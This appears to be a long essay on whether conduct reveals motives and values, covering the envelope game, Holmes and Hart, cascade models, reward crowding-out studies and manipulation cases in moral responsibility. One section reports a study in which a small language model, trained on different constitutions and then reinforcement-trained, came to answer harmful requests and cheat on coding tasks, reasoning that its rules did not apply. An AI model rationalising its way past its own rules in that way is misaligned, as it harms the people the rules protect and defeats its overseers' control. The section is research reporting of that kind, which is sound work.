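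Hoffman and colleagues also relied on experiments where people who had to decide quickly were more cooperative, which suggested that people are generous first and calculate later. A large *Registered Replication Report* cast doubt on this. Among people who kept to the time limits, those who decided quickly contributed about 10 percentage points more, compared with 15 in the original study. But excluding everyone else can make the two groups differ in other ways. Overall, the results suggested that this selection produced the gap and that time pressure itself had no effect. The envelope game doesn't depend on time pressure making people more cooperative, but this finding removes one of the phenomena that Hoffman and colleagues used it to explain.

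### Suspicion of people who look

Observers can also be wrong about what looking at the payoffs means. The first experiment in *To know or not to know?* (Capraro and Kuilder, 2015) had 1,088 participants across all conditions. Some chose between a fair option, which gave them and a stranger 20 cents each, and a selfish one, which gave them 30 cents and the stranger 10. They knew which option was fair but not the amounts, which they could ask to see before choosing. Other participants predicted their choices and won 20 cents if correct.

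The guessers overestimated by about 23 percentage points how often people who had looked were selfish. Those who looked were no more selfish than people whom the researchers had simply told the amounts. This isn't very surprising, since about 90% of those with the choice decided to look, and a group that large can't differ much from everyone. Even if half of all participants had been selfish and everyone who didn't look had been fair, only 56% of those who looked would have been selfish.

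Capraro and Kuilder got a different result when they asked people about their habits. In their second experiment, 213 people rated how much they usually try to find out before deciding whether to do something for someone, such as lending a friend money. Each then divided 10 cents with a stranger. People gave about half a cent less for each additional point on the five-point scale, but their ratings accounted for only about 3% of the differences in what they gave. A third experiment, with 161 people and a game in which both players made a choice, suggested the same relationship, but the result was borderline.

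Capraro and Kuilder suggest that people who actually looked felt slightly guilty about it and made up for it by being fair, though the researchers accept that they may have missed a real effect. Alternatively, the two questions may measure different things. Someone who says she usually finds out more first is summing up years of requests from friends, some of them expensive. If she clicks to see whether an option pays 20 or 30 cents, she may only be curious.

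Observers also disagree about what looking means. In the second experiment, 54% of them expected more generosity from a person who said she gathered very little information than from one who said she gathered a lot, but 26% expected less. The minority has a point, because a father who asks how long an errand will take may want to know whether he can be back in time to collect his children, and someone who promises help without asking may not have thought about whether she can provide it. Hoffman and colleagues themselves say that people want a politician to think carefully about how many soldiers a war would kill. People distrust a politician who thinks about how the war would affect the next election.

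### When nobody can see the look

The envelope game only partly compares people whose conduct is the same. Rosa's attendance would be identical under two of her strategies, but opening a message is also part of her conduct, and Ben can see it. If he couldn't, he could end the arrangement only in response to her defecting. She would then open every message in secret and stay away when the offer was high, since that is worth 8.4 to her, compared with 5 for always attending. Ben would lose by this, so he should end the arrangement. The model therefore explains trust only if people can't easily look in secret.

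Hoffman and colleagues think others can often tell when someone is calculating. People who are weighing something up may ask questions or take longer to answer, and sometimes they blush or stammer. The economist Robert Frank had earlier explained love as a visible commitment to stay. Critics objected that a person could evolve to be in love today and leave tomorrow. Hoffman and colleagues need only the weaker assumption that people can't hide their calculating, but they admit that nobody has yet shown this to be true of love.

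Owners in the two villages might have no way to tell the groups apart if reward-led villagers hand in every wallet as promptly and cheerfully as committed ones. The game still shows why an owner would benefit from knowing which village she was in, since the finders' motives are a clue to what they would do with a wallet that held much more money.

### Not looking because it pays

Rosa may leave the message closed because she is fond of Ben and doesn't care what the other job pays. Or she may leave it closed because she knows that Ben would drop her if she looked, and has worked out that 5 is more than 4.4. If so, she is as led by reward as anyone in the second village, though she checks her interests once instead of every week.

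A test like those psychologists use to detect altruism would be to see what people do when nobody can find out whether they checked the price of helping. In Engeler and Raihani's experiment, 22% of people didn't check the price in that condition, compared with 31% when observers could see. If being observed never makes anyone more likely to check, then roughly seven in ten of those who didn't check in front of observers wouldn't have checked in private either. The rest were apparently doing it for show. Some of those seven in ten may simply have been in a hurry, but on the whole people who helped without checking did give more back.

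Rosa's reason for not looking makes little difference to Ben, though. As long as she doesn't know what the message says, even a selfish Rosa does best by coming to the stall every Saturday, so he is as safe with her as with a friend. The game therefore explains why people care whether someone is calculating case by case, which is not quite the same as caring whether she values them for their own sake.

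The two would behave differently if the other jobs improved permanently. If the high offer rose from 10 to 13, the average temptation would be 5.3, and a selfish Rosa would leave without opening the message. Hoffman and colleagues accept this consequence in the case of love. They predict that a single tempting alternative won't make people fall out of love, but that a lasting change in their prospects, such as unexpected success, might. A husband who stays only until his prospects improve gives his wife care only while it suits him, and Pettit says that isn't love.

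Hoffman and colleagues nevertheless think their model makes room for "authentic altruism", because people who attend only to the good they do for others win enough trust to make up for what they sacrifice. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) shows how this could happen even between people who meet only once. Player 2 sees whether player 1 looks at how tempting it is to defect, and then decides whether to deal with her. Suppose cooperating gives each of them 1 point. If player 1 defects, she gets nothing at ordinary times and 2 points at tempting ones, while player 2 loses 5. If tempting times occur 30% of the time, player 2 will refuse to deal with anyone who looks, since she would defect when tempted and he would lose 0.8 points on average. But he can safely deal with someone who doesn't look, because defecting blindly would bring her only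 0.6 points on average, less than the 1 she gets by cooperating.

When the temptation to defect is high, player 1 still cooperates and gives up a point she will never get back, which would look like altruism to someone who saw only that choice. Hilbe and colleagues calculate that her sacrifice is part of a strategy that benefits her on average, since she gets 1 each time and would get nothing if she looked.

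Player 1 isn't necessarily acting for the payoff, just as people don't eat doughnuts in order to survive. She may care about player 2, or she may only want him to trust her. The payoffs are the same either way, so we can't tell from the game which is true. But the game does counter one argument for egoism, that real concern for others would be too disadvantageous to survive.

### Explaining a concern and justifying it

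Hoffman and colleagues also apply their model to Kant. They argue that people judge an act by its motive because motives help to show who will treat others well when it isn't in their interest. In their account, people feel disgust at someone who uses others merely as a means because that person is liable to mistreat them once it becomes convenient.

Even if this is why people care about motives, the origin of a concern doesn't show that it is mistaken. Someone might conclude that caring about motives is only a leftover habit when a reward never fails, since people no longer need motives to predict conduct. But parents presumably evolved to love their children because loved children were more likely to survive, and nobody thinks that a mother has no reason to love a child who is perfectly safe.

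The explanation weakens one argument on Kant's side, which is that almost everyone admires people who do good without thinking of themselves, so such motives must be valuable in themselves. If people would admire them even if their motives had no value in themselves, because unselfish people make safer partners, the admiration is weaker evidence. The case for moral worth then has to rest on arguments about what earns credit, such as those about Huckleberry Finn and the shopkeeper.

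People may even admire acts that do no good. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* presents a model in which people win trust by making sacrifices for a shared project. Contributing earns trust because it takes the kind of sacrifice that shows they would also make sacrifices to repay someone's trust. The size of the public benefit doesn't affect whether they contribute, and they could win the same trust with a display of loyalty that required sacrifice but helped nobody.

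Hoffman and colleagues draw a bolder conclusion about taboos. People who refuse even to consider trading a sacred value, such as life, for money or convenience seem trustworthy, so they gain by supporting laws that forbid such trades. Hoffman and colleagues infer that these laws, including bans on euthanasia, are bad for society overall because everyone else bears the burden. That inference is much too hasty, because although some people may support a ban partly to look principled, it might also protect patients from pressure to die, and the envelope game gives no evidence of how often that happens.

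## What happens to the two groups when the reward changes?

Suppose owners in the reward-led village stop tipping, and neighbours stop noticing who hands in wallets. Nobody there has any reason left to return one, while people in the committed village have the same reason as before. If people decided alone and their wishes stayed fixed, roughly speaking, the first group would stop returning wallets and the second would continue. But people also watch what their neighbours do, and a reward can change what they want.

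### Holmes's bad man

Legal philosophers have long argued about a similar case, with penalties in place of tips. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, in *The Path of the Law* (1897), advised anyone who wants to know the law and nothing else to look at it as a bad man would. The bad man cares nothing for his neighbours' ethical rules, but he wants to keep his money and stay out of jail, so he wants to know what the courts are likely to do. Holmes wrote that "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact" were all he meant by the law. On this view, a legal duty is only a prediction that a court will make someone suffer for doing, or failing to do, a certain thing.

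Holmes's bad man sees no difference between a fine and a tax of the same amount. Holmes compares someone who takes property under a law that permits it with someone who takes it wrongfully and can't give it back. Each has to pay the owner the property's fair value and no more, so Holmes asks what legal difference it makes to call one taking right and the other wrong.

The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in *The Concept of Law* (1961), which broke with a long tradition of treating coercion as a defining feature of law. Thomas Adams traces that tradition from Hobbes to Holmes. One of Hart's examples is a red traffic light. Suppose an observer watches a crossing for a month and notes that nearly every driver stops at red, and that the police usually fine those who don't. Her notes could be the same whether drivers only want to avoid fines or treat the light as a reason to stop. Hart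 called the second attitude, accepting a rule as a standard for oneself and others, the internal point of view. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law* (2019), a set of course notes, makes the point with a stop sign, which means "stop", not that you might have to pay a fine if you don't.

According to Shapiro, in *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, a driver who accepts the rule intends to stop at red lights, criticises people who drive through them, and doesn't object when others criticise them too. She uses words like "ought" and "wrong" in her criticism.

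Hart thought this attitude explains things that fear of penalties can't, such as why people criticise those who break a rule and why others find the criticism fair. People don't treat mere habits this way. As Shapiro remarks, nobody tells herself that she should have said "um" more often today. Hart thought the attitude also explains how a legal system can exist. A city can have a law against jaywalking even if everyone there jaywalks, because its officials accept a test for what counts as law and the ban passes it. On Hart's account, then, a legal system needs officials who hold this attitude, even if every ordinary citizen is a bad man.

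The attitude also affects what happens when the penalty fails. If drivers only predict fines, they will feel free to drive through whenever they are sure of escaping one. If they accept the rule, they still have a reason to stop after the cameras break, and they will still blame someone who doesn't. The observer can't tell from her month of notes which to expect.

This distinction is not quite the same as the difference between the two villages. Hart allowed that people can accept a rule for any reason, including long-term self-interest, tradition or a wish to do as others do, and even while realising that it is morally objectionable. As Shapiro puts it, judges might apply the law simply to pick up their paychecks. So a reward-led villager could take the internal point of view towards the rule about wallets. He might tell his children that they ought to hand wallets in, and scold a neighbour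 who kept one, because he has concluded that living by the rule benefits him in the long run. He would probably keep following it after a few missed tips. If the tips stopped for good, he would have to reconsider, though by then he might care about the rule for its own sake.

### What a defender of Holmes can say

Holmes was answering a narrower question than Hart's. He called the law "the witness and external deposit of our moral life", and he asked readers to ignore morality only while they learned what the law was. A client who wants to know whether he will have to pay damages doesn't need to hear about his neighbours' attitudes. Luban (1997) adds in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer* that Holmes's taste for radical rhetoric led him to overstate the conclusions he meant to establish. Green notes in *Hart’s positivism* that the American legal realists, who shared Holmes's interest in courts,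 maintained that people really want to know how judges will rule.

A defender can also say that the bad man can use other people's attitudes as evidence. To predict what drivers will do during a police strike, he should find out how many of them accept the rule about red lights. That is a good reply, but it concedes much of Hart's point, because the bad man then needs to distinguish drivers who accept the rule from those who obey it only to avoid punishment.

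The prediction theory works least well for the judge. A judge deciding a case can't find out what the law requires by predicting her own decision. She needs a reason to decide one way or the other, and an accepted rule can give her one. Hart thought definitions like Holmes's exaggerate truths that others had neglected. In *Persistent Questions*, the opening chapter of his book, he observes that nobody has found it illuminating to define medicine as "what doctors do about illnesses".

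### When one villager's pay stops

The drivers in Hart's example each respond to a light. People often respond to each other as well, so ending a reward can affect people who never received it.

Suppose all ten people in a village hand in the wallets they find. One does it only because the council pays him. The other nine are unpaid and think returning wallets is good, but none of them wants to feel foolish for being the only honest one. If we number these nine from 1 to 9, member *k* continues only if at least *k* other villagers do.

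While the council pays, each of the nine members has nine companions, which is enough even for member 9, who needs all nine. When the pay stops, the paid man quits. Member 9 then has only eight companions, so she quits. That leaves member 8 with seven, so he quits too, and so on down to member 1, who needs one companion and has none. All ten quit, although only one of them was doing it for the money.

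Now suppose member 9 needs eight others instead of nine. When the paid man gives up, each of the remaining nine still has eight others, which is enough for everybody, so all nine continue.

The result depends on where in the line the more persistent person stands. If member *k* needs only *k* − 1 others, and the rest are unchanged, then *k* people continue returning wallets. If member 1 needs no others, she continues alone, without affecting anyone else. The same small change in member 5 would keep five people going.

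While the pay lasted, the two versions of the village had the same record. After it ended, an observer who assumed that everyone who stopped had acted for the money would count ten such people in the first version and one in the second, though the true number is one in both. Taking away a reward is a good way to find out why someone acts if she decides alone, as the students who watched Elaine did. In a group, the researcher has to take it away from one person while everyone else carries on.

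It isn't clear whether the nine belong in the committed group, because their numbers are consistent with two different motives. Some may want owners to have their money back but think it unfair to be the only ones who go to any trouble. Others may only want to fit in, which would make approval their reward.

The first version of the village would recover if the council started paying again. The paid man would return, giving member 1 the companion she needs. The two of them would be enough to bring in member 2, and eventually all ten would be handing in wallets. The second version doesn't need the pay to keep nine people handing in wallets, but if a scandal made everyone stop for a week, member 1 would have no companion and nobody would start again. Two villages with the same people, motives and lack of pay could then behave in opposite ways because of what happened last year.

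### Support that people only pretend to give

The economist Timur Kuran (1989) used similar reasoning in *Sparks and prairie fires* to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. He starts from what he calls preference falsification, which means publicly supporting something other than what one privately prefers. The Czech dissident Václav Havel (1979) gave the best-known example in *The Power of the Powerless*, a greengrocer who puts up the regime's slogans merely to ingratiate himself. A passer-by would see the same slogans in the window of a shopkeeper who believed them.

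Kuran supposes that a person's public stance affects her in two ways:

*V*(*y*) = *R*(*y*) + *N*(*y* | *x*)

*x* is what she privately prefers and *y* is what she says in public. *R*, her gain from her reputation, is larger when more people publicly take the same side. *N*, her gain from being true to herself, shrinks as *y* moves away from *x*. The formula leaves out her hopes for the country because one ordinary person has almost no effect on who governs. In a review of Kuran's later book, Rasmusen (1998) accordingly separates the benefit of getting the outcome one wants from the benefits of expressing oneself and being well thought of.

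Each person therefore has a threshold, the size the opposition must reach before she will join it. *Streets and Crowds in (Post-) Communist Romania* describes this as the point where she would lose less by joining than by continuing to pretend. The University of Rochester's *COU 4*, a course exercise based on Kuran's model, explains that numbers matter mainly because joining a handful of protesters can get you killed, while joining thousands carries little personal risk.

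The term *N* accounts for holding a value. An earlier theory by the economist Gordon Tullock has no such term, so everyone in it changes sides as soon as they would benefit. In Kuran's theory, a failing government's supporters leave at different times, and those who like it most leave last. Many Iranians who had cheered the Shah while he was secure went over to his opponent, Ayatollah Khomeini, during the revolution of 1978–79, as the Shah's defeat became more likely. Others who had cheered him kept supporting him at great personal risk even after he had fallen.

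*Now out of Never* (1991), in which Kuran applies the theory to Eastern Europe, appeared soon after the communist governments there fell. His own example also has ten people. Their thresholds, as percentages of the population, are

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100.

The first person opposes the government whatever anyone else does, so the opposition stands at 10%. Nobody else will join until it reaches 20%. Then the second person has an unpleasant encounter at a government ministry, and her threshold drops from 20 to 10. She joins, which brings the opposition to 20%. That is enough for the third person to join, then the fourth, and so on until the opposition reaches 90% and includes everyone except the tenth person.

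In the earlier article, Kuran measures how close a society is to such a collapse by taking the share of people a revolution would win over and subtracting the rise in expected opposition needed to start it. In one of his cases, people would have to expect more than 50% to oppose the government, and opposition would then grow to 80%, so the measure is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. In another, they would have to expect just over 20%, and everyone would then join the opposition, so it is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Yet both societies start with no public opposition and look equally calm.

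### Eastern Europe in 1989

Kuran argues that East Europeans who hid their dislike of their governments made those governments seem invincible, and so misled one another as well as outsiders. Soviet tanks had crushed earlier uprisings in Hungary and Czechoslovakia, but under Mikhail Gorbachev people began to expect that the tanks would stay away. That lowered the expected penalty for protest, and the first protests lowered it further for everyone else. In Leipzig, the crowds at the Monday demonstrations grew week by week in the autumn of 1989. A few months later, pollsters asked East Germans whether they had expected such a peaceful revolution a year earlier. Only 5% said yes without qualification, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise.

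Other revolutions surprised people who had good reason to foresee them. Sixteen months before Iran's monarchy ended, a CIA study judged the Shah's position very secure. Khomeini predicted victory in public, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would survive. That December, his lieutenants were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

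In an interview with Yascha Mounk, Kuran says that people dislike falsifying their preferences, and that millions may be ready to stop if others go first. This is hard to test in advance because nobody can observe a person's threshold (how many others must go first) until that person acts, and some set of thresholds will fit almost any outcome, including a regime that lasts for decades. Kuran accepts that such revolutions will keep surprising people, so the theory is better at explaining why forecasts fail than at making them. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) uses computer simulations of the theory to study why these cascades are possible but rare. In *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, Slee (2012) complains that important things got lost as commentators stretched such theories to cover social media and the Arab Spring.

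The theory still gives a good reason not to infer conviction from a long record of good conduct. Everyone could attend the parade for fifty years even if almost all of them wanted to stay at home. When people take their slogans down overnight, an observer may make the opposite mistake and conclude that nobody ever believed them, although some of the people who took theirs down last probably did.

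### Late parents

In all these examples, people's values stay much the same while the rewards and penalties change. Some psychologists and economists think rewards and penalties can change the values too.

In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents collected their children late and a teacher had to wait with them. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, roughly $3, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents rose and settled at about twice its earlier level. The number remained at that level after the centres dropped the fine about three months later. There was no such change at the other four centres, which never had a fine.

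Holmes's bad man always saw a fine as just a price. Before the fine, the Haifa parents may have felt that it was wrong to keep a teacher waiting, and the fine may have led them to see her extra time as something they could buy. If so, they kept the new view after the fine ended.

But the parents' values may not have changed. Gneezy and Rustichini point out that a small fine also gives parents information. Before the fine, they might have worried that the centre would do something drastic about repeated lateness. The fine showed them how little it would do, and they still knew this after it was removed. The thresholds may also explain the continued lateness. Once enough parents are coming late, nobody feels like the only rude one, and the lateness can sustain itself. A fine of 500 shekels would presumably have got everyone there on time while it was in force.

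### Paying people to do what they enjoy

Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan looked for a change in motivation more directly in a 1999 meta-analysis of 128 experiments. In a typical experiment, people work on an interesting puzzle and some are paid. The experimenter then leaves them alone with the puzzle and some other amusements, and measures how long they keep working on it without pay. People who had been promised a reward for doing or finishing the task later spent less time on it, by a little over a third of a standard deviation. Praise increased the time by about as much. Unexpected rewards made no clear difference, which suggests that the drop in motivation comes from working for a reward rather than from receiving one.

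Judy Cameron and David Pierce had found much less harm in an earlier meta-analysis, and the two sides disagreed for years about which experiments to include and how to group them. In 2001, Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko published a larger meta-analysis of 145 studies. They agreed that a tangible reward can reduce interest if people already enjoy the task, expect the reward and receive it regardless of how well they do. They also found that rewards tended to increase interest when the task was dull. Since Deci's team focused mainly on interesting tasks, the two teams' findings conflict less than their papers' titles suggest.

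We can't learn much about moral values from either. Someone can enjoy a puzzle without thinking it matters whether anyone solves it, and walking three miles in the rain to return a stranger's wallet isn't fun. If returning wallets is like a dull task, a reward might even help people come to care about it, as the coins may have done for the villager whose parents paid her as a child.

### Paying for blood

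Blood donation is closer to the wallet case, because donors give up an hour for a stranger they will never meet. In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), the British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued that paying for blood drives away people who donate out of concern for others.

Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson tested the idea in Sweden in 2008. They asked 262 students to take the health examination that new blood donors need. Among women, 52% agreed without payment, but only 30% agreed when offered 50 kronor, about $7. When the women could give the money to a children's cancer charity instead, 53% agreed. Payment had no significant effect on the men. Titmuss's argument doesn't explain why payment would discourage only women, and a difference between subgroups in a sample this small needs confirmation.

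Later trials with real donors mostly haven't found that rewards put them off:

- Lorenz Goette and Alois Stutzer offered lottery tickets to past donors in Switzerland. The offer raised the share who gave by about 5 percentage points, from 42%, mostly among people who had given less regularly before.
- Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim worked with the American Red Cross and offered gift cards worth $5, $10 or $15. More people gave blood when there was a card, and larger cards attracted more of them. Some of these donors would otherwise have given at another place or time.
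- Claudia Niza and colleagues pooled the available experiments in 2013 and found no clear effect on the number of people who gave.

In the American trial, Lacetera and colleagues found no lasting effect, good or bad, after the cards ran out. Florian Schneider, Pol Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion with much better data in a study of COVID-19 vaccination in Sweden. They paid a random group of people to get their first dose, then used national records and surveys to see what these people did and thought later. The payment didn't reduce uptake of later, unpaid doses or weaken people's moral attitudes or trust.

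The fear that a tip will corrupt the committed village seems exaggerated, at least for a single modest payment. These studies don't cover a lifetime of payments, or a child who has never seen anyone hand in a wallet without being paid. They also measure only behavior, so they wouldn't show whether a donor who gives just as often after the gift card might care a little less about the patient and be hoping for another card.

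### Why a reward can put people off

Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole's *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006) explains how a reward could backfire without changing anyone's values. In their model, people do good deeds because they care about the result, want the reward, and want to be seen, by themselves or others, as caring and not greedy. A reward makes the deed a weaker sign of good motives. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that half of all villagers care about the owners of lost wallets. Without a reward, 80% of those who care and 10% of the others return a wallet they find, so 89% of the people who return one care. With a reward, 90% and 70% do, so only 56% of the people who return one care. Among people who keep the wallet, the share who care rises from 18% to 25%. The gap in reputation between returning a wallet and keeping it therefore falls from 71 points to 31. If the reward is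 small and a villager mainly wants a good name, she may lose more in reputation than she gains from the reward, and stop returning wallets.

The model fits the Swedish women, who could protect their reputation by giving the money to charity. It also predicts that pay works better in private. Dan Ariely, Anat Bracha and Stephan Meier found this in 2009, when they had people earn donations for a charity by doing a simple task. Paying the participants themselves as well made them work harder when nobody was watching, but had little effect when others could see them.

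If Bénabou and Tirole are right, the people who stop returning wallets once tips are offered aren't necessarily the ones who cared most about the owners. A villager who only wants the owner to stop worrying has no reason to keep a wallet just because someone offers a tip, since she can refuse the money. Someone who stops because returning a wallet no longer looks generous was acting at least partly for esteem. In that case, the tip has displaced esteem, which was itself a reward, and Titmuss's lost donors were less purely altruistic than he supposed.

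### Language models with different reasons for the same rules

It is hard to get people to follow the same rules for different reasons and then reward them all for breaking those rules. In November 2026, Khursheed, Morris and Roger did this in *It's Just a Small Weapon* with gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. They trained copies of it on three constitutions, documents that describe how the model should behave. All three contained the same five rules, including rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. One gave no reasons for the rules. Another said that the rules bind the model because the constitution assigns them. The third derived the other rules from loyalty to America.

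The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward answers to harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. In a test before this training, the original model gave harmful answers to 8% of such requests. After 60 steps, it gave them to 82%, compared with 60% for the models that had learned a constitution. After 120 steps, that difference had almost gone. The reasons made little difference throughout, as the three kinds of model gave harmful answers at about the same rate and none consistently kept its other preferences better. Rewarding other models for cheating on programming tasks gave a similar result, although the researchers tried only two of the constitutions in that experiment.

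The rules still appeared in the models' reasoning. In 92% of the harmful answers from models with a constitution, the reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". After the same training, only 34% of the original model's harmful answers included such an argument. The people who tossed Batson's coin and then ignored the result seem to have done something similar.

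The study is weak evidence that values give no protection against rewards. It used one small model and trained it only once on each constitution. More importantly, the third constitution says the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI, which is close to the reasoning of Kant's shopkeeper. Khursheed and colleagues didn't test a constitution that says to avoid harm for the sake of the people who would be harmed. The training also altered the models directly rather than just offering them a reward, whereas a villager who hears about a new tip can still draw on the values she had that morning.

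## Does it matter whether a value was chosen or installed?

Two women in the committed village return every wallet they find because they care about the owners. One of them used to be selfish and spent years learning to pay attention to other people. The other kept whatever she found until last week, when the village elders secretly altered her brain. She now cares about the owners as sincerely as her neighbour does and thinks it good to help them. Neither woman is seeking a reward. They differ only in where their concern came from, and the second woman's is an installed value.

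Philosophers mostly discuss such cases to work out when people are morally responsible for what they do, that is, when they can deserve praise or blame for it. On the structural view, responsibility depends only on how a person's mind is organised when she acts, while on the historical view it also depends on how her mind came to be that way.

### Ann and Beth

The best-known example comes from Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995), and Talbert (2009) retells it in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*. Ann is a very productive philosopher who developed her devotion to work "under her own steam". Her colleague Beth gets less done, so their dean has brainwashers secretly instill Ann's values in Beth. When Beth reflects on her new preferences, she finds they all support a life of philosophical work, and she embraces it wholeheartedly. Mele thinks Ann governs herself but Beth only seems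 to, since the dean chose the direction of Beth's life.

*Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2019) gives a simpler version. Beth finds that she wants to study instead of going on a camping trip she had planned. The wish surprises her, but she weighs the reasons on both sides and stays home, which offends her friends.

The dean obviously wronged Beth, but philosophers still disagree about whether her devotion to work is really her own and whether she is to blame for letting her friends down. These questions should be answered separately, even though people who feel sorry for Beth will want to say that she is a victim, that the devotion isn't hers and that her friends should forgive her.

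### A kind woman with a killer's values

Mele also describes cases with higher stakes than a missed camping trip, in which manipulators reverse people's values overnight. Cyr's *Review of Alfred Mele's Manipulated Agents* quotes the story of Sally, one of the kindest people on earth. As a teenager she was self-centred, petty and somewhat cruel, but she worked hard to improve, and now she can't even want to do anyone serious harm. One night, psychologists replace her values but leave her memory intact. She wakes up wanting to kill George, a neighbour she has always found unpleasant. The desire surprises her, but she sees no good reason to resist it as long as she can get away with it, and she kills him that afternoon. That night, while she sleeps, the psychologists restore her old values.

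Sally's new values come from a man called Chuck. When he was younger, Chuck enjoyed torturing animals but sometimes felt guilty about it, so he set out to stop feeling guilty and succeeded. He has just killed a homeless man. De Marco and Cyr point out in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* that Sally and Chuck may have similar motives, values and abilities when they kill, yet many people will judge that only Chuck is responsible.

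The end of the story may explain some of this reaction. The woman who wakes up the next morning is as gentle as ever, and it would be cruel to send her to prison for life. But that is a reason not to punish her now, which is a separate question from whether she was responsible that afternoon. We can judge her responsibility more easily if we imagine that the psychologists never restored her.

People might also excuse Sally because they blame the psychologists instead. De Marco and Cyr therefore describe Natalie, whose values change in the same way because of a strange electromagnetic storm over her house. No one else is to blame for Natalie's change, so anyone who excuses her too must have a different reason.

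### Standing behind what one wants

Harry Frankfurt's structural view implies that Sally is responsible for killing George. Frankfurt asks whether a person endorses the desires she acts on. In his example, two drug addicts have cravings too strong to resist. One hates her craving, which moves her against her will. The other is glad to have his, so he may be responsible for taking the drug even though he would have taken it anyway. Sally is like the willing addict because she has no reservations about her desire to kill George and it fits the rest of her mind. For Frankfurt, it makes no difference that psychologists arranged this.

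Oddly, this implies that the more thoroughly someone takes over your mind, the less of an excuse you have. If the psychologists had given Sally a single murderous desire and left her other values alone, the desire would probably have horrified her, and Frankfurt could have excused her if it had overpowered her. Because they replaced her other values too, she is responsible on his view.

Talbert agrees with Frankfurt about people like Sally, but for a different reason. He holds that we blame people for treating others with contempt or disregard, so we need to know what a person counts as a reason and how much weight she gives to other people's interests. On this account, some manipulation does leave the victim blameless. In the thriller *The Manchurian Candidate*, brainwashed soldiers act without using their own judgement at all. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagines having an urge to turn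 on every radio he sees, although he doesn't want to listen to anything. Someone who acts on an irresistible urge like that isn't expressing an attitude to anybody. But Beth, like Ann, acts on what seem to her to be good reasons.

Suppose Beth deliberately injures Ann to delay Ann's research. Talbert argues that if Ann may not blame her, Ann has to regard the injury as she would an accident or a mauling by a wild animal. Yet Beth acted calmly, and she did it because she cared more about her own success than about Ann. Talbert also finds it hard to believe that Beth could go ten years without deserving praise or blame for anything. And if she becomes responsible at some point, it is unclear what has changed, since she will always examine her values in light of the ones the dean gave her.

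Talbert is surely right about the tenth year, but the first day is less clear. Ann can recognise that Beth's contempt is real and still think the dean, not Beth, should answer for it. By the tenth year, Beth has also seen many times what her ambition does to other people and carried on regardless, which she had no chance to do on the first day.

### What the psychologists took away

On Mele's historical view, Sally has an excuse because of the values she used to have. His condition, in plain words, is that a person isn't responsible for an act if all of the following are true:

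1. For years, until manipulators changed her, her values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
2. She was responsible for having those values.
3. Very recently, the manipulators suddenly and radically changed her values so that the act appealed to her. She didn't consent to this and wasn't responsible for it.
4. As a result, either she can't bring herself to do anything else, or she could do so only by relying on values that the manipulators also gave her and that are nothing like her old ones.

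Sally meets all four parts of the condition, but Chuck doesn't, because nobody manipulated him. The condition is quite narrow. It doesn't clearly excuse Beth for missing the camping trip, because even a fairly idle philosopher can sometimes want to stay in and study. It also doesn't cover people whose families shaped them from birth, who had no earlier values to lose.

Talbert objects that historical views lead to a regress. Chuck chose to become a wholehearted killer, but only someone who already found that life attractive would choose it. If historical views require him to be responsible for his values, they should presumably also require him to be responsible for finding those values attractive, and so on back to a time before he could choose anything.

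Mele can answer this, because his condition doesn't require Chuck to have created himself. Newborn babies aren't responsible for anything. If they grow into people who are responsible for some of what they do, then a person can be responsible for an act without being responsible for any part of the state of mind that produced it. Sally's excuse is that she had made herself into someone who couldn't have had her murderous values, not that she didn't choose them.

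Sally's excuse is still a little strange because it depends on a character that no longer exists when she kills George. Why her earlier efforts should matter so much is also unclear. A woman who had always been gentle without trying might not be responsible for her gentleness. The condition then wouldn't excuse her for the same murder, though she seems no guiltier than Sally. Mele can say that the condition's four parts together are enough for an excuse, and that other histories may be enough too.

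### Taking responsibility for how one decides

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set a more positive condition, which Fischer (2006) explains in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*. An act must come from a way of deciding, or "mechanism", that responds to reasons and belongs to the person. She makes the mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it, which requires her to come to believe that her choices affect what happens and that she is a fair target for reactions such as gratitude and resentment. She must base these beliefs on evidence, which children normally get as they learn what follows from their behaviour. If manipulators installed the beliefs, she wouldn't have taken responsibility for the mechanism.

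Sally is a harder case for Fischer and Ravizza's account than she first appears. She took responsibility for her ordinary way of deciding long ago, and on the day of the murder she still deliberates. They can excuse her only if deliberating with values someone just implanted is a different mechanism, one she has never made her own. That seems reasonable, but it is hard to tell whether two mechanisms are different without first deciding who is responsible.

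Mele's main counterexample, which Fischer and Ravizza discuss in *Replies* (2000), is Phil, a kind man who gives to good causes and helps his neighbours. Phil regards moral responsibility as a useful myth and thinks that nobody really deserves praise or blame. One night, surgeons give him the belief that he does deserve praise and blame for what he does. The next morning he helps to build a house for charity, as he often does, and thinks he deserves some credit for it. He didn't get that belief from evidence, so by Fischer and Ravizza's standard he hasn't taken responsibility. Yet few people would deny him credit for building the house, presumably because he was already kind before the surgery.

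### People without a past

Imaginary people who come into existence fully formed test both views. Mele's example is Athena, who appears by magic with a full set of beliefs, desires and values, and can drop any of them. On the structural view, she can deserve credit for a kind act in her first moment, since her mind is in order. On Fischer and Ravizza's view she apparently can't, since she hasn't had time to learn anything from what she has done.

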